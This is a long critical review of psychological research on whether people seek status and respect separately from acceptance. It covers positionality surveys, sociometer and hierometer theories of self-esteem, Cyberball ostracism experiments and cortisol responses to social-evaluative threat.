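If we treat unequal societies as evidence that people pursue status, and equal ones as evidence that people stop each other from pursuing it, then no society could count against the hypothesis. It would be more useful to know whether hunters in these groups privately want others to recognise their skill, and whether those who get no recognition are worse off.

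Some people in unequal societies also seem content with a modest place. In one study of real groups, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55 per cent of people wanted to be at or near the top. Anderson and colleagues reply that people generally prefer high rank, and that those who choose a lower one do so because they think the group expects it. This explanation may be true of some of them, but it also suggests that many people give up rank when it conflicts with good relations with the group.

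The strength of the motive also seems to vary. People's sense of their social standing predicts well-being more strongly in the United States than in Japan. The motive could still be universal, because even a fundamental motive can be stronger in some people than in others.

### Lists of needs that leave status out

Several well-known theories of basic motives don't include status. In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan recognise three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others). Researchers in this tradition have found that people who achieve goals such as wealth and good looks are not much happier as a result.

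Anderson and colleagues object that these studies combined status with money, power and attractiveness in a single measure. If status made people happier and the others did not, the combined measure could hide the effect. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the studies leave the question open.

People who care most about power, control and prominence tend to be less happy than others. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues suggest that longing for status may lower well-being even though having it raises well-being. Hunger is similar, in that people feel worse when they want food and better when they have it.

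In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared ten candidate needs by asking students about their most satisfying experiences. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem ranked above popularity and influence. But popularity is closer to being liked, and influence is closer to power, so the study was a weak test of the wish for respect.

A better reason to leave status off the list is that competence might explain the same findings. People mostly earn respect by being good at things, and being good at things is satisfying even when nobody is watching. To separate competence from status, researchers would have to compare equally skilled people who receive different amounts of respect. The ladder experiment comes close, because participants' skills were the same whichever rung they looked at. But participants who compared themselves with someone nobody respects may have felt more capable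 as well as more respected.

### Respect or rank?

Most of this evidence doesn't show whether people want a lot of respect or more respect than others get, because the member of a group who gets the most respect also ranks highest. In their study of college students, Anderson, Kraus and colleagues measured each person's status relative to the group's average, so they couldn't test whether students were happier in groups where everyone was highly respected.

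Other parts of the evidence mainly concern either rank or level of respect. In the health studies people report which rung they are on, and the income studies compare neighbours, so both concern rank. The ladder experiment does too, since nobody's actual level of respect changed. Tay and Diener's question about respectful treatment concerns a level, and possibly only the minimum that everyone is owed.

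Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tried to separate the desire for status from the need to belong. They put 226 students in groups of five and gave them false feedback about how the group had rated each member's status on a seven-point scale. They told each student that his or her own rating was 4 or 6, and that the others had typically received 4 or 6.

Students with a 6 felt better when the others had a 4 than when the others also had a 6, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded that only relative status mattered.

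But they had also told the students that the ratings would decide who led the group in a later exercise. Since only one student could lead, a 6 gave little advantage if everyone else had a 6 too. The comparison between the two equal conditions also involved only 113 students, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from a higher level of respect.

Anderson and Hildreth then asked 715 people online to choose between two groups. In group A, their own status would be 5 and the average for everyone else would be 6. In group B, the others' average would be 4, and their own status would be from 3.33 to 5, depending on which of seven versions they saw. Seventy-five per cent chose group B when it offered the same 5 as group A, 53 per cent when it offered 4.08, and 27 per cent when it offered 3.33.

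To summarise the answers, Anderson and Hildreth used an index called the degree of positionality, or γ. For someone who finds the two groups equally attractive,

γ = ln(x_B / x_A) ÷ ln(y_B / y_A)

where x is the person's own status, y is everyone else's average, and the subscripts stand for the groups. A person with a γ of 0 cares only about his own level and wouldn't give up any of it to outrank others. A person with a γ of 1 cares only about the ratio of his status to theirs. Someone who can't decide between 5 among 6s and 4.08 among 4s has a γ of 0.5. The average estimate was 0.52, so people gave about equal weight to their level of status and their relative status.

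This fits badly with the experiment, in which the level seemed not to matter at all. Anderson and Hildreth suggest that people in the survey played down their competitiveness to look good. The contest for leader in the experiment explains the difference at least as well. The survey may also have encouraged competitive answers, because it defined status partly as having others follow one's wishes. A group can't follow everyone's wishes when they conflict, though it can admire all its members.

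By contrast, earlier research by Tyler and Blader (2002) found that people cared about their own level of status and not about outranking others. Anderson and Hildreth object that this work measured status through things like performance at school. Their own studies avoid that problem but rely on one artificial contest and one set of hypothetical choices. There is good evidence that people want respect, but much less evidence that people who already had plenty of it would still want to outrank others.

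## Being liked and being respected: what each predicts

Respected people are usually liked as well, so effects attributed to status, such as those in the 2012 well-being studies, could be due to acceptance instead. Some researchers have therefore studied respect and liking together.

### Three ways to tell them apart

The easiest way to measure being liked and being respected separately is to ask matching questions about each. Huo, Binning and Molina (2009), in *Testing an Integrative Model of Respect*, gave school pupils a set of statements that all began "Most of the time I feel that people at school". Some endings concerned status, such as "respect my achievements" and "value my opinions and ideas", and others concerned liking, such as "like me as a person" and "feel warmly towards me". Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues (2016), in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, used longer versions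 for adults. Their status list included "see me as an important person", and their acceptance list covered belonging as well as liking. Because the two lists share an opening and an answer scale, any difference in their results is unlikely to come from the format.

These questionnaires record only what people believe others think of them. To measure those opinions directly, researchers can have everyone in a group rate everyone else on respect and on liking. The ratings also show how far raters agree about each person (consensus) and whether pairs of people rate each other alike (reciprocity). One would expect more consensus about respect and more reciprocity in liking. Ten engineers may agree about which of them is the best engineer but prefer different companions at lunch. Friends usually like each other, but a trainee who looks up to a surgeon can't expect her to look up to him.

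Marc Fournier studied status and acceptance among adolescents in 2009. According to Mahadevan and colleagues, he found that the two differ in consensus and reciprocity, although people with more of one tended to have more of the other. They also cite his study as one of several in which people's reports of their own status and acceptance roughly matched what others said, which gives some reassurance about the questionnaires.

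To test for causation, which questionnaires and ratings cannot establish, researchers give people randomly assigned false feedback. They tell some people that others will respect them and some that others will like them.

### How strongly the two correlate

The table below applies the standard correction for measurement error to the correlation in each survey. The ceiling is the highest correlation the two scales could be expected to show, given their reliabilities. Huo and colleagues' scales had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.76, so their ceiling was √(0.86 × 0.76), or about 0.81.

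| Survey | People | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 1,377 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, first survey | 626 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| The same, second survey | 680 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Mahadevan and colleagues (2018), first survey | 940 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| The same, second survey | 627 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

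On these estimates, feeling respected and feeling liked share between 41 and 51 per cent of their variance. Researchers often begin to doubt that two scales measure different things when the corrected correlation passes about 0.85. To reach that threshold, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.69 in the school survey and 0.75 to 0.78 in the others. All five observed correlations are lower than this.

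The true correlation could be somewhat higher or lower. People in a cheerful mood may agree both that others like them and that others admire them, which would raise it. The choice of questions also affects it. When Mahadevan and colleagues analysed the answers to all 20 questions, most of the status questions grouped together, as did most of the acceptance questions, but three questions about approval formed a separate group. The researchers dropped those three, which probably made status and acceptance look a little more distinct.

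Two of the discarded items, about whether people approve of how one lives and behaves, were among the five that Huo and colleagues had used to measure status. A quiet, well-behaved pupil could score well on those two without anyone looking up to him. In the later research, the items most closely tied to status were about being important and being "a high-status individual", which sound more like rank. So the school survey and the later surveys measured slightly different things, though both were called status.

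Huo and colleagues also tested whether one underlying quantity could explain the answers to all nine of their questions. That model fit poorly, scoring 0.85 on an index where 0.95 or more is good, while a model with two correlated quantities scored 0.96.

They then compared both scales with a plain statement that people at school "have a lot of respect for me". Agreement correlated at 0.57 with feeling liked and 0.52 with status, or 0.40 and 0.28 after adjusting each for the other. Pupils who say that people respect them therefore seem to be reporting at least as much about being liked as about their status. The same could be true of the people who answered Tay and Diener's question about respect.

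### Engagement, well-being and depression

Huo and colleagues wanted to know whether status and liking matter for different things. They surveyed pupils at two public high schools near Los Angeles about their engagement with the school (pride in it and willingness to help out there) and their well-being (self-esteem and general mental health). The coefficients below are standardised, and those for status control for liking, and vice versa.

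| | Engagement | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Liking | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.31 |

Huo and colleagues expected status to predict engagement. They argue that groups give status to members who contribute, which rewards those members and reminds them how the group wants people to behave. But pupils may also gain respect by volunteering. The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show whether the respect or the volunteering came first.

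The finding that liking matters more for well-being is less secure. Before any adjustment, status and liking had almost the same correlation with self-esteem (0.28 and 0.29) and the same correlation with mental health (0.26). The difference appears only in a model that separates the two overlapping measures and corrects for measurement error. It is safer to conclude that both are correlated with well-being.

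Experiments by Russell Spears and his colleagues had suggested that being liked matters most in how people respond to their group. The researchers told participants how competent and likeable the other members found them. As Huo and colleagues describe the results, people whom the group thought competent but didn't much like felt worst, though they were no less committed to the group. Huo and colleagues suggest that the setting explains the disagreement with their own findings, since their pupils were describing a community that mattered to them rather than a laboratory group. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it by running the same study in both settings.

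The pattern also varied between groups of pupils, which Huo and colleagues hadn't predicted. Status predicted well-being among girls (0.25) and among African American and Latino pupils (0.27), but not significantly among boys (0.04) or among White and Asian American pupils (0.11).

Another study of adolescents found nearly the opposite sex difference. *Being admired or being liked* reports on 1,046 Dutch pupils with an average age of 13 and a half. Their classmates named who was good at learning, good at sports and good-looking, and whom they liked, disliked or considered a best friend. Depressive problems were most strongly associated with being bad at sports among boys and with not being liked among girls. The result for boys is odd if status matters little to their well-being. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because being good at sports isn't the same as being respected,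 and the Dutch researchers asked classmates, whereas Huo and colleagues asked the pupils themselves. But together they don't clearly show how boys and girls differ.

Fournier's study of adolescents concerned the theory that depression evolved as a way of giving in, because an animal that stops fighting when it is losing a contest avoids further injury. If the theory is right, people of low rank should be more prone to depression even when others like them. The study also measured self-esteem, and *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* cites it as evidence that status and acceptance are each associated with higher self-esteem after adjusting for the other.

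### What self-esteem might be for

Psychologists have two main theories of why other people's opinions affect self-esteem in this way. Mark Leary and his colleagues proposed the first, sociometer theory, in 1995. They start from the need to belong, and argue that noticing early signs of rejection would have helped our ancestors. In their theory, self-esteem is a gauge of how accepted a person is. It falls when others become less accepting, and the unpleasant feeling prompts the person to be friendlier and more helpful until others accept them again, much as the discomfort of hunger prompts people to eat.

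*Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* introduced hierometer theory, in which self-esteem plays a similar role for status but has a different effect. People who lose status think less of themselves and become less assertive, while those who gain it think better of themselves and push harder. So people whose status has fallen adjust to their new position instead of fighting to regain the old one the way a hungry person looks for food.

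This could be useful because competing for status is risky. Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues compare it to poker, where players with good cards raise and players with bad cards fold. Someone with high status probably has skills, resources or allies that make the next contest easier to win, while someone who lacks them may do better to give way. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* cites research on German fighter pilots in the Second World War. After a bulletin praised a former comrade's success, the best pilots shot down many more planes and died no more often than before. The others shot down only a few more and died at a higher rate.

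The anthropologist Jerome Barkow had earlier suggested that people pursue prestige to maintain their self-esteem. Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues take this to imply that people who lose status should become more assertive to make up for the loss. Hierometer theory implies that they should become less assertive, so the two ideas can be tested against each other.

Sociometer theory comes in two versions, which makes it harder to test against hierometer theory. In the original, self-esteem tracks whether others include and accept someone. In a later version, it tracks relational value, which is how much others value their relationship with the person, whatever the reason. One reason might be that the person is good at their job, so a defender of the later version can agree that self-esteem rises with status. Evidence of a separate effect of status therefore counts only against the original version.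 But the later version rules out much less and doesn't specify how status in particular should affect behaviour.

### Surveys of self-esteem and narcissism

Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues tested the theories with two kinds of self-regard, self-esteem and narcissism. People with high self-esteem think they are good enough, while narcissistic people think they are better than others and entitled to more. Narcissism here means an ordinary trait that everyone has to some degree, not a disorder. Because narcissists care more about admiration than affection, the researchers expected narcissism to correlate with status but not with acceptance.

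The table shows partial correlations, which measure each link after adjusting for the other kind of standing. The 2016 figures also adjust for the other kind of self-regard.

| Survey | Status and self-esteem | Acceptance and self-esteem | Status and narcissism | Acceptance and narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| 2016, second | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
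| 2018, first | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 2018, second | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

Self-esteem rose with both status and acceptance in all four surveys, and to a similar degree. Narcissism rose only with status. In two of the surveys, people who felt more accepted were significantly less narcissistic. Mahadevan and colleagues suggest that this link depends on which narcissism questionnaire is used. The questionnaire in their second survey has many items about rivalry, such as finding it hard to bear when someone else is the centre of attention, and people with that attitude may be hard to like.

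The results for self-esteem are fairly robust. The researchers registered their plan for the second 2018 survey in advance, and used different questionnaires for self-esteem and narcissism from those in the first. In the first survey, adjusting for age, gender and five broad personality traits reduced the standardised coefficient for status from 0.31 to 0.23 and for acceptance from 0.33 to 0.16, but both remained significant. The link between status and self-esteem was stronger among introverts and disappeared among the most extraverted 9 per cent. The link between acceptance and self-esteem disappeared among the least agreeable 15 per cent. Gender made no significant difference to either link, so the gap between boys and girls in the Los Angeles schools did not reappear among these adults.

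The results for narcissism are harder to interpret, because someone with a grand opinion of himself will probably believe that other people admire him, whether or not they do. One of the narcissism items reads "I know that I am good because everybody keeps telling me so". Mahadevan and colleagues checked whether a few overlapping items produced the link between status and narcissism, and found that every status item correlated with narcissism, at between 0.17 and 0.35. But the same pattern would appear if narcissists exaggerated their status in general. These surveys didn't include ratings by other people, which would settle the matter.

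The 2016 surveys also tested how self-esteem relates to behaviour. People with higher self-esteem described themselves as more assertive (partial correlations of 0.29 and 0.27), as hierometer theory implies. They also described themselves as friendlier (0.36 and 0.32), which seems to be the opposite of what sociometer theory implies, since on that theory people with low self-esteem should work hardest to be liked. When the researchers added depression or anxiety to the analysis, the link with assertiveness hardly changed, but the link with friendliness was no longer significant.

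Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues concede that this may be unfair to sociometer theory. They asked how people usually feel and behave, and a sudden drop in acceptance might still make someone friendlier for a while. People who have been left out for years may have given up trying. Causation could also run the other way in both cases, since friendly people get more invitations and assertive people may win more respect. The surveys are much better evidence that self-esteem correlates with both status and acceptance than that it controls how people pursue them.

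Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues also cite two very large cross-cultural studies by Jochen Gebauer and his colleagues, in which extraversion predicted self-esteem but agreeableness did not. Mahadevan's group associates extraversion with getting ahead and agreeableness with getting along, so they take the result as a sign that self-esteem depends more on status. But extraverts also make friends more easily, so this is weak evidence about status.

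### Status items in studies of acceptance

Self-esteem may depend on both acceptance and respect, but much earlier research seemed to show that it depends on acceptance alone. Mahadevan and colleagues argue that some of this research mixed the two together. In one of the original studies of sociometer theory, Leary and his colleagues asked people about 16 imaginary events, including getting into an honour society, dropping out of college and getting a bad evaluation from a boss. An honour society accepts people for their achievements, so a student who feels proud of getting in may be responding to the recognition rather than to being included.

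They make the same complaint about a 2008 study by Koch and Shepperd, who compared the effects of acceptance and competence. Participants learned what a friend had supposedly said about them, and the friend's statements of acceptance included "strong admiration" and "tremendous respect".

In 2001, Leary, Cottrell and Phillips tried to separate dominance from acceptance by telling people how much others wanted them as the leader of a group or as a member. But nobody can lead a group without belonging to it, so some people received both kinds of favorable feedback at once.

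The criticism of these three studies is fair, but it applies much less to experiments in which others simply leave someone out, because being left out of a game reveals little about a person's achievements. So the older research still supports a link between acceptance and self-esteem, but it probably overstates how much of the effect was due to acceptance alone.

### Changing one and not the other

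To avoid this problem, Mahadevan and colleagues ran two experiments in which they varied status and acceptance independently. They told students that a company had developed a test of how much other people would value them in life. The students read a fake journal article about the test and answered 90 questions on a computer, which then gave them two scores unrelated to their answers.

Each student received two scores from a computer. One ranked the student's potential for status above that of either 89 or 36 per cent of young adults, and the other ranked potential for acceptance above that of either 91 or 34 per cent. Students with a high status score read that people would admire them and value their opinions, while those with a high acceptance score read that people would enjoy their company and feel warmly towards them. Some students were therefore told that they would be liked but not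 respected, and others that they would be respected but not liked.

The researchers excluded students who had guessed the purpose and, in the second experiment, a few who had technical problems. This left 104 students in the first experiment and 259 in the second. The table gives the approximate difference, in standard deviations, between students with high and low scores.

| | Self-esteem, first experiment | Self-esteem, second experiment | Narcissism, first experiment | Narcissism, second experiment |
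|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low status | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| High or low acceptance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 (not significant) | −0.4 |

Telling students that people would like them raised their self-esteem, and so did telling them that people would respect them. Each effect held with the other kind of feedback controlled, which is the strongest evidence in this research that status matters in its own right. The students also seem to have understood the feedback, since those told they would be respected did not expect to be liked more than the others did. In the second experiment, if anything, they expected to be liked slightly less.

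The second experiment also allows a test of whether respect can make up for not being liked. On a scale from 1 to 8, the average self-esteem in the four groups was:

| | High acceptance | Low acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| High status | 6.87 | 4.94 |
| Low status | 4.37 | 3.94 |

Expecting acceptance added 1.93 points to self-esteem among students who expected plenty of respect, but a statistically insignificant 0.43 among those who expected little. If respect could stand in for liking, acceptance should have mattered less to the students who expected plenty of respect. Students who expected respect without acceptance felt somewhat better about themselves than those who expected acceptance without respect, but both groups were far below the students who expected both.

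In the second experiment, being liked and being respected each seemed to be worth more when people had both. This suggests that the two are not interchangeable, which is awkward for the idea that people want respect only as another way of getting accepted. In the first experiment, however, each kind of feedback had about the same effect regardless of the other. Neither experiment gives any sign that respect compensates for dislike.

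Some of the effect of status in the table may come from concerns about money and competence, so the larger effects don't show that people care more about status. The researchers matched the two messages for length, style and percentile, but the status message covered more than respect. It told high scorers that they would probably have prestigious careers and become wealthy, and low scorers that they were less gifted than their peers and would probably need financial help from the state at some point. A student could feel bad about being told this without caring what anyone thinks of her.

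The findings on narcissism have a further weakness in how it was measured. In the first experiment, one of the questions was whether the student felt more capable than other people right then. The computer had just told half the students that they were, so agreeing may show only that they believed it. The second experiment used a single scale from "humble" to "narcissistic", and people who have just been told that they are warm and sympathetic may prefer to call themselves humble.

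Research on children by Eddie Brummelman and others, which Mahadevan and colleagues also mention, avoids these problems. Children whose parents overvalued them tended to be more narcissistic, while those whose parents were warm tended to have higher self-esteem. This pattern fits the experimental results, although overvaluing a child is only roughly like giving someone status, and the link could have other causes.

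In the experiments, all the students were responding to a forecast about their future that they had read only minutes earlier. None of them actually gained or lost anyone's respect, and over three quarters were women. The surveys asked about people's real lives, but they relied on what online volunteers, mostly in Western countries, said about themselves at one moment. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement about self-esteem is more credible than either result would be alone.

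### Tests since 2020

Later research by the same group has mainly extended the findings on status. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer*, with 2,018 participants in five studies, examined why richer and better-educated people have slightly higher self-esteem. The researchers proposed that money and education raise self-esteem mostly because they bring respect from other people. Two graduate students with the same income and qualifications, for example, will probably feel very differently about themselves if their department thinks one is brilliant and the other mediocre. In one experiment, making people's socioeconomic status seem higher raised both their self-esteem and how respected they felt. A further experiment, which varied respect directly, supported the idea that respect links socioeconomic status to self-esteem.

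Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) ran six studies with 1,719 participants for *How Does Social Status Relate to Self-Esteem and Emotion?* Raising people's status raised their self-esteem and reduced depression, anxiety and shame, but not guilt. That exception makes sense, because people can feel guilty about something nobody else knows they did, while shame depends more on how they look to others. In two other experiments, they raised self-esteem directly, and this also reduced depression, anxiety and shame. They conclude that status affects these emotions at least partly through self-esteem.

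This fits the older idea that low rank leads to depression and adds experimental evidence to what had mostly been correlations. But the depression was a passing state, not an illness. The studies also varied status without varying acceptance, so people may have felt better partly because they expected those who respected them to like them too.

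## What experiments on exclusion and loss of standing show

Experiments on exclusion have the same problem in reverse. They take away acceptance, but people who are ignored may also think that others look down on them.

Most of these experiments use Cyberball, a computer game that Kipling Williams and his colleagues introduced in 2000. The participant believes he is throwing a virtual ball with two or three other people, but a program controls the other players. Some participants get the ball as often as the other players. The rest receive it twice at the start, and then the others throw it only to each other, without explanation, until the game ends, usually within five minutes. Williams calls this treatment ostracism, meaning that others both ignore and exclude someone.

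Participants then usually answer questions about four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control over events, and meaningful existence, which is roughly the feeling of mattering and being noticed.

*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball experiments with a total of 11,869 participants. On each experiment's first measure after the game, ostracised people scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included people. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average ostracised person scored worse than about 91 per cent of included people. In 19 experiments with a standard design (three players, 30 throws, and questions about needs straight after the game), the difference was 2.05 standard deviations, an effect larger than all but a few experiments in social psychology produce.

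On the last measure, which participants completed an average of about five minutes after the game, the difference was 0.73. This doesn't show that half of the effect fades in five minutes, because the first and last measures often concerned different things. In some studies people recovered fully within ten minutes, while in another, socially anxious people were still recovering after 45 minutes. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (2024) reports that ostracised participants were still in a worse mood after a special debriefing. Several hours later, they still reported a more negative effect from the experiment than included participants did.

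The size of the effect varied widely, even among the 19 similar experiments. Sex, age and country made no reliable difference, but the average participant was about 20 and only 3 per cent of the studies came from Asia.

### Does exclusion lower felt status?

None of the four needs is a need for status, and the questions that measure them mix status with acceptance. In Williams's standard questionnaire, feeling liked counts towards self-esteem, feeling important towards meaningful existence, and feeling powerful towards control. Someone who minded only the loss of status could therefore score badly on three of the four needs. The score for control is especially hard to interpret, because a player who never gets the ball really has no control over the game.

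If people care about acceptance because they want lasting relationships, exclusion by people they would never want as friends should hurt less. In 2007, Gonsalkorale and Williams told some participants that the players excluding them belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. These participants felt about as bad as participants excluded by members of their own group. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* describes a repeat of the experiment with a new, direct measure of whether the exclusion hurt. When the researchers combined their results with the original ones, they found no significant reduction in the effect.

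Exclusion by some people could still hurt somewhat less than exclusion by others, since the original experiment had fewer than 100 participants and may have been too small to detect the difference. Hartgerink and colleagues estimated that an experiment would need about 2,186 people to reliably detect the typical change that a second factor, such as who does the excluding, makes to the effect of ostracism on later measures. The average experiment of this kind had 110.

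If the result is right, it's hard to explain by either motive, since most people want neither friendship nor admiration from the Klan. One explanation is that a snub is more humiliating when it comes from people one looks down on, which would be a concern about status. Another is that people react automatically to any sign of exclusion, because for our ancestors missing a real rejection was worse than worrying about an imaginary one.

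Several experiments that Leary and Gabriel describe support the second explanation. Participants felt rejected even when researchers had warned them that a computer fault would keep the ball from reaching them. They were also upset when they earned money for not getting the ball, and when they knew that the ball might "explode" on them. Even when researchers told them that a computer program was excluding them automatically, participants reported less belonging and a worse mood. Since a program can't dislike anyone or look down on them, at least part of the effect doesn't depend on what people believe others think of them. Some of it may just be frustration at not getting to play.

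Researchers can also vary the reason for the exclusion. *Kip Williams's List of Cyberball Publications* includes a 2010 paper by Carter-Sowell and colleagues on people ostracised for being better or worse than the other players. Its title begins "Strides for belonging trump strides for superiority", which suggests that being better than the others did not make up for being left out. That would count against the idea that exclusion hurts only because it seems to show inferiority. But being better than others is not the same as having their respect. People usually ask a respected colleague for advice, whereas no one deferred to these players.

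Other laboratory methods of rejection combine loss of acceptance and loss of status in different proportions. Leary and Gabriel list studies in which participants learned that others had voted them out of a group, had chosen them last for a team, or did not want to get to know them better. Being chosen last for a team usually reflects on a person's skill as well as on how much others like him, whereas a stranger who doesn't want to meet again has mainly withheld acceptance. A finding about "rejection" that pools these studies therefore can't be attributed to loss of acceptance alone.

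In another method, researchers tell people that a personality test shows they will probably end up alone. This threatens their relationships without implying that others look down on them, and it often leaves people numb instead of upset. Leary and Gabriel object that the method reveals little about rejection, since nobody has rejected these people. They compare it to studying hunger by telling people they will be hungry one day. The same objection applies to the forecasts that Mahadevan and colleagues gave students.

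It's also unclear how much rejection lowers self-esteem. In 2010, Blackhart and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that acceptance raised self-esteem compared with neutral treatment, but that rejection did not reliably lower it. This is a problem for sociometer theory, in which a fall in self-esteem signals rejection. Leary and Gabriel reply that people often take neutral feedback as rejection, so the comparison groups may have felt rejected too.

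Some researchers suggest that rejected people hide their low self-esteem. They cite a study that found a drop in self-esteem using an implicit measure, which infers people's attitudes to themselves without asking directly. But the experiments in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* found no such drop after Cyberball, though the researchers who ran them note that implicit measures of self-esteem have serious problems.

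There is better evidence that people underestimate their own reactions. Leary, Gallagher and colleagues (2003) found that approval and disapproval changed the self-esteem even of people who said that others' opinions didn't affect how they felt about themselves. However, someone can disapprove of a person's character or ability, so this result doesn't show which kind of opinion people care about.

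### What people do after exclusion

There is much less evidence about what excluded people do than about how they feel. Only 14 of the 120 Cyberball experiments had a first measure that concerned how participants treated or felt about others. The effects on these measures were weaker and depended more on the circumstances.

According to Leary and Gabriel, people most often respond to exclusion by trying to connect with someone. They become more eager to make new friends, rate other people more positively and copy their mannerisms. They also get better at telling real smiles from fake ones. These responses fit a wish for acceptance better than a wish for status, since copying someone's mannerisms makes that person like you more but is unlikely to impress them.

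Studies of substitutes for human company support the same conclusion. In one, ostracised participants reported less distress if there was a dog in the room. In another, people whom nobody had picked for a group task felt better after writing about their best friend. A dog can offer affection but little esteem, so these people seem to have been missing warmth. It would help to know whether writing about an achievement they were proud of works just as well. If it does, the friend and the dog may just have been pleasant distractions.

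Some other responses to exclusion could serve either motive. Excluded people agree to more requests, perhaps to be liked. But hierometer theory implies that losing status makes people less assertive, which should also lead them to agree more often. Excluded people may also work harder on a group task, which makes them more useful to the group and could bring them either status or acceptance.

Exclusion can also make people greedier and more materialistic. Leary and Gabriel interpret this as an attempt to be accepted, reasoning that people value those who have resources. But wealth and possessions seem at least as likely to be a way of gaining status.

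Aggression is harder to explain as an attempt to be accepted, because it is likely to bring more rejection. In experiments that let excluded people blast others with noise or serve them hot sauce, they sometimes punish whoever excluded them, or even someone who had nothing to do with it. The aggression could be an attempt to regain standing or control, but hierometer theory doesn't predict it either. Leary and Gabriel mention frustration, revenge and the hope of feeling better, none of which requires a wish for status.

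Some people withdraw after being rejected. In one experiment, participants who had to interact with someone who had rejected them moved further away and turned their bodies aside. They may have wanted to avoid a second rejection, but people may also keep their distance because they have just looked foolish.

In 2009, Richman and Leary proposed conditions under which exclusion makes people friendlier, more hostile or more distant, because without such conditions the need to belong could seem to explain any response. In their model, people try to reconnect if they value the relationship and think they can repair it or find another. They turn hostile if they see no hope of repair and blame the person who rejected them, and they withdraw if they expect rejection everywhere.

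These conditions make the theory easier to test, but they concern people's relationships, not their status. Someone who cares about status should react more strongly when others see the exclusion, even if it does the same damage to the relationship. An experiment could test this by comparing public with private exclusion.

Even a wish for company doesn't prove that someone has lost acceptance. Park and Maner (2009) studied threats to people's confidence in their looks, in which nobody was excluded. Among people who based their self-worth on their appearance, those with high self-esteem wanted to be with others after such a threat, while those with low self-esteem wanted to avoid them. As Park and Maner point out, though, people closely associate being attractive with being accepted, so a threat to confidence in their looks may also seem like a threat of rejection.

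### Is rejection a kind of pain?

In 2003, Naomi Eisenberger and her colleagues scanned people's brains while they played Cyberball. Exclusion increased activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to physical pain. Some psychologists concluded that people evolved to experience rejection as a form of pain, which would support the idea that acceptance is a basic need.

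But this region is active in many situations, including when something unexpected happens, and being ignored in a friendly game is unexpected. In 2014, Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues compared people's brain responses to painful heat and to pictures of a former partner who had ended the relationship. Both activated some of the same regions, but the detailed patterns of activity differed enough for a computer to distinguish them.

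Even if the brain's responses to exclusion and pain do overlap, that wouldn't show that acceptance and status are separate motives. To show that, researchers would also have to scan people who are losing respect but not acceptance, and find a different response from the one to exclusion.

### Being wanted as a leader

In *Deconfounding the effects of dominance and social acceptance on self-esteem*, Leary, Cottrell and Phillips (2001) tried to vary standing and acceptance separately. In two experiments, they gave people false feedback about how dominant and how accepted they were in a laboratory group. Each kind of feedback affected self-esteem independently of the other. In the second experiment, this was true whether people said they cared more about acceptance or dominance.

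This is evidence against the idea that self-esteem responds only to acceptance, but it is weaker than it looks because being wanted as a leader overlaps with being wanted as a member.

In a third study, which used questionnaires, feeling accepted explained substantially more of people's general self-esteem than feeling dominant did. Feeling accepted by particular people in their lives was also associated with higher self-esteem, but thinking that those people saw them as dominant was not.

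The 2001 questionnaires suggest that people care less about dominance than about acceptance, but leave open how much they care about respect. Someone has reason to feel good if his wife admires him, but not if she finds him domineering. When Mahadevan and colleagues later asked about respect and admiration instead of dominance, status was linked to self-esteem about as strongly as acceptance was.

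### Cortisol and the fear of judgement

Experiments on stress provide evidence that doesn't depend on how people describe their feelings. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, combined 208 laboratory studies of 6,153 healthy adults. The studies measured cortisol, a hormone that helps to release energy and often rises under threat. On average, the tasks raised cortisol 0.31 standard deviations above its level beforehand.

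Dickerson and Kemeny expected cortisol to rise most in tasks where other people could judge a performance badly, a condition they call social-evaluative threat. They counted a task as having this threat if there was an audience, if the researchers recorded the performance, or if someone else did or might do better. Cortisol rose by 0.67 in these tasks and by 0.15 in the others.

Participants' control over the task also mattered. Some tasks were impossible to do well, for example because of the time limit, or had unpleasant effects that participants could not stop. The next table shows how the two features combined.

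| Type of task | Studies | Rise in cortisol |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, such as watching a film | 21 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Performance, with neither feature | 24 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Performance, uncontrollable | 69 | 0.32 |
| Performance, with social-evaluative threat | 43 | 0.35 |
| Performance, with both features | 51 | 0.92 |

In a typical task with both features, people give a speech and then do timed mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Cortisol was still raised 41 to 60 minutes after such tasks, but returned to normal within 40 minutes after the other tasks. One laboratory had contributed many of these studies, but the average was still 0.88 without its studies.

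The unpleasantness of the tasks does not fully explain the results. Upsetting films did not raise cortisol. In the 69 studies in which people reported how they felt before and after, tasks with social-evaluative threat were no more distressing than other tasks.

Failure alone also seems to have little effect. In one of the studies, participants succeeded or failed at a task without an audience, and cortisol hardly changed in either group (−0.02 and −0.10). Uncontrollable tasks without an audience did raise cortisol on average, but Dickerson and Kemeny point out that the experimenter was still there and may have seemed to be judging the participants.

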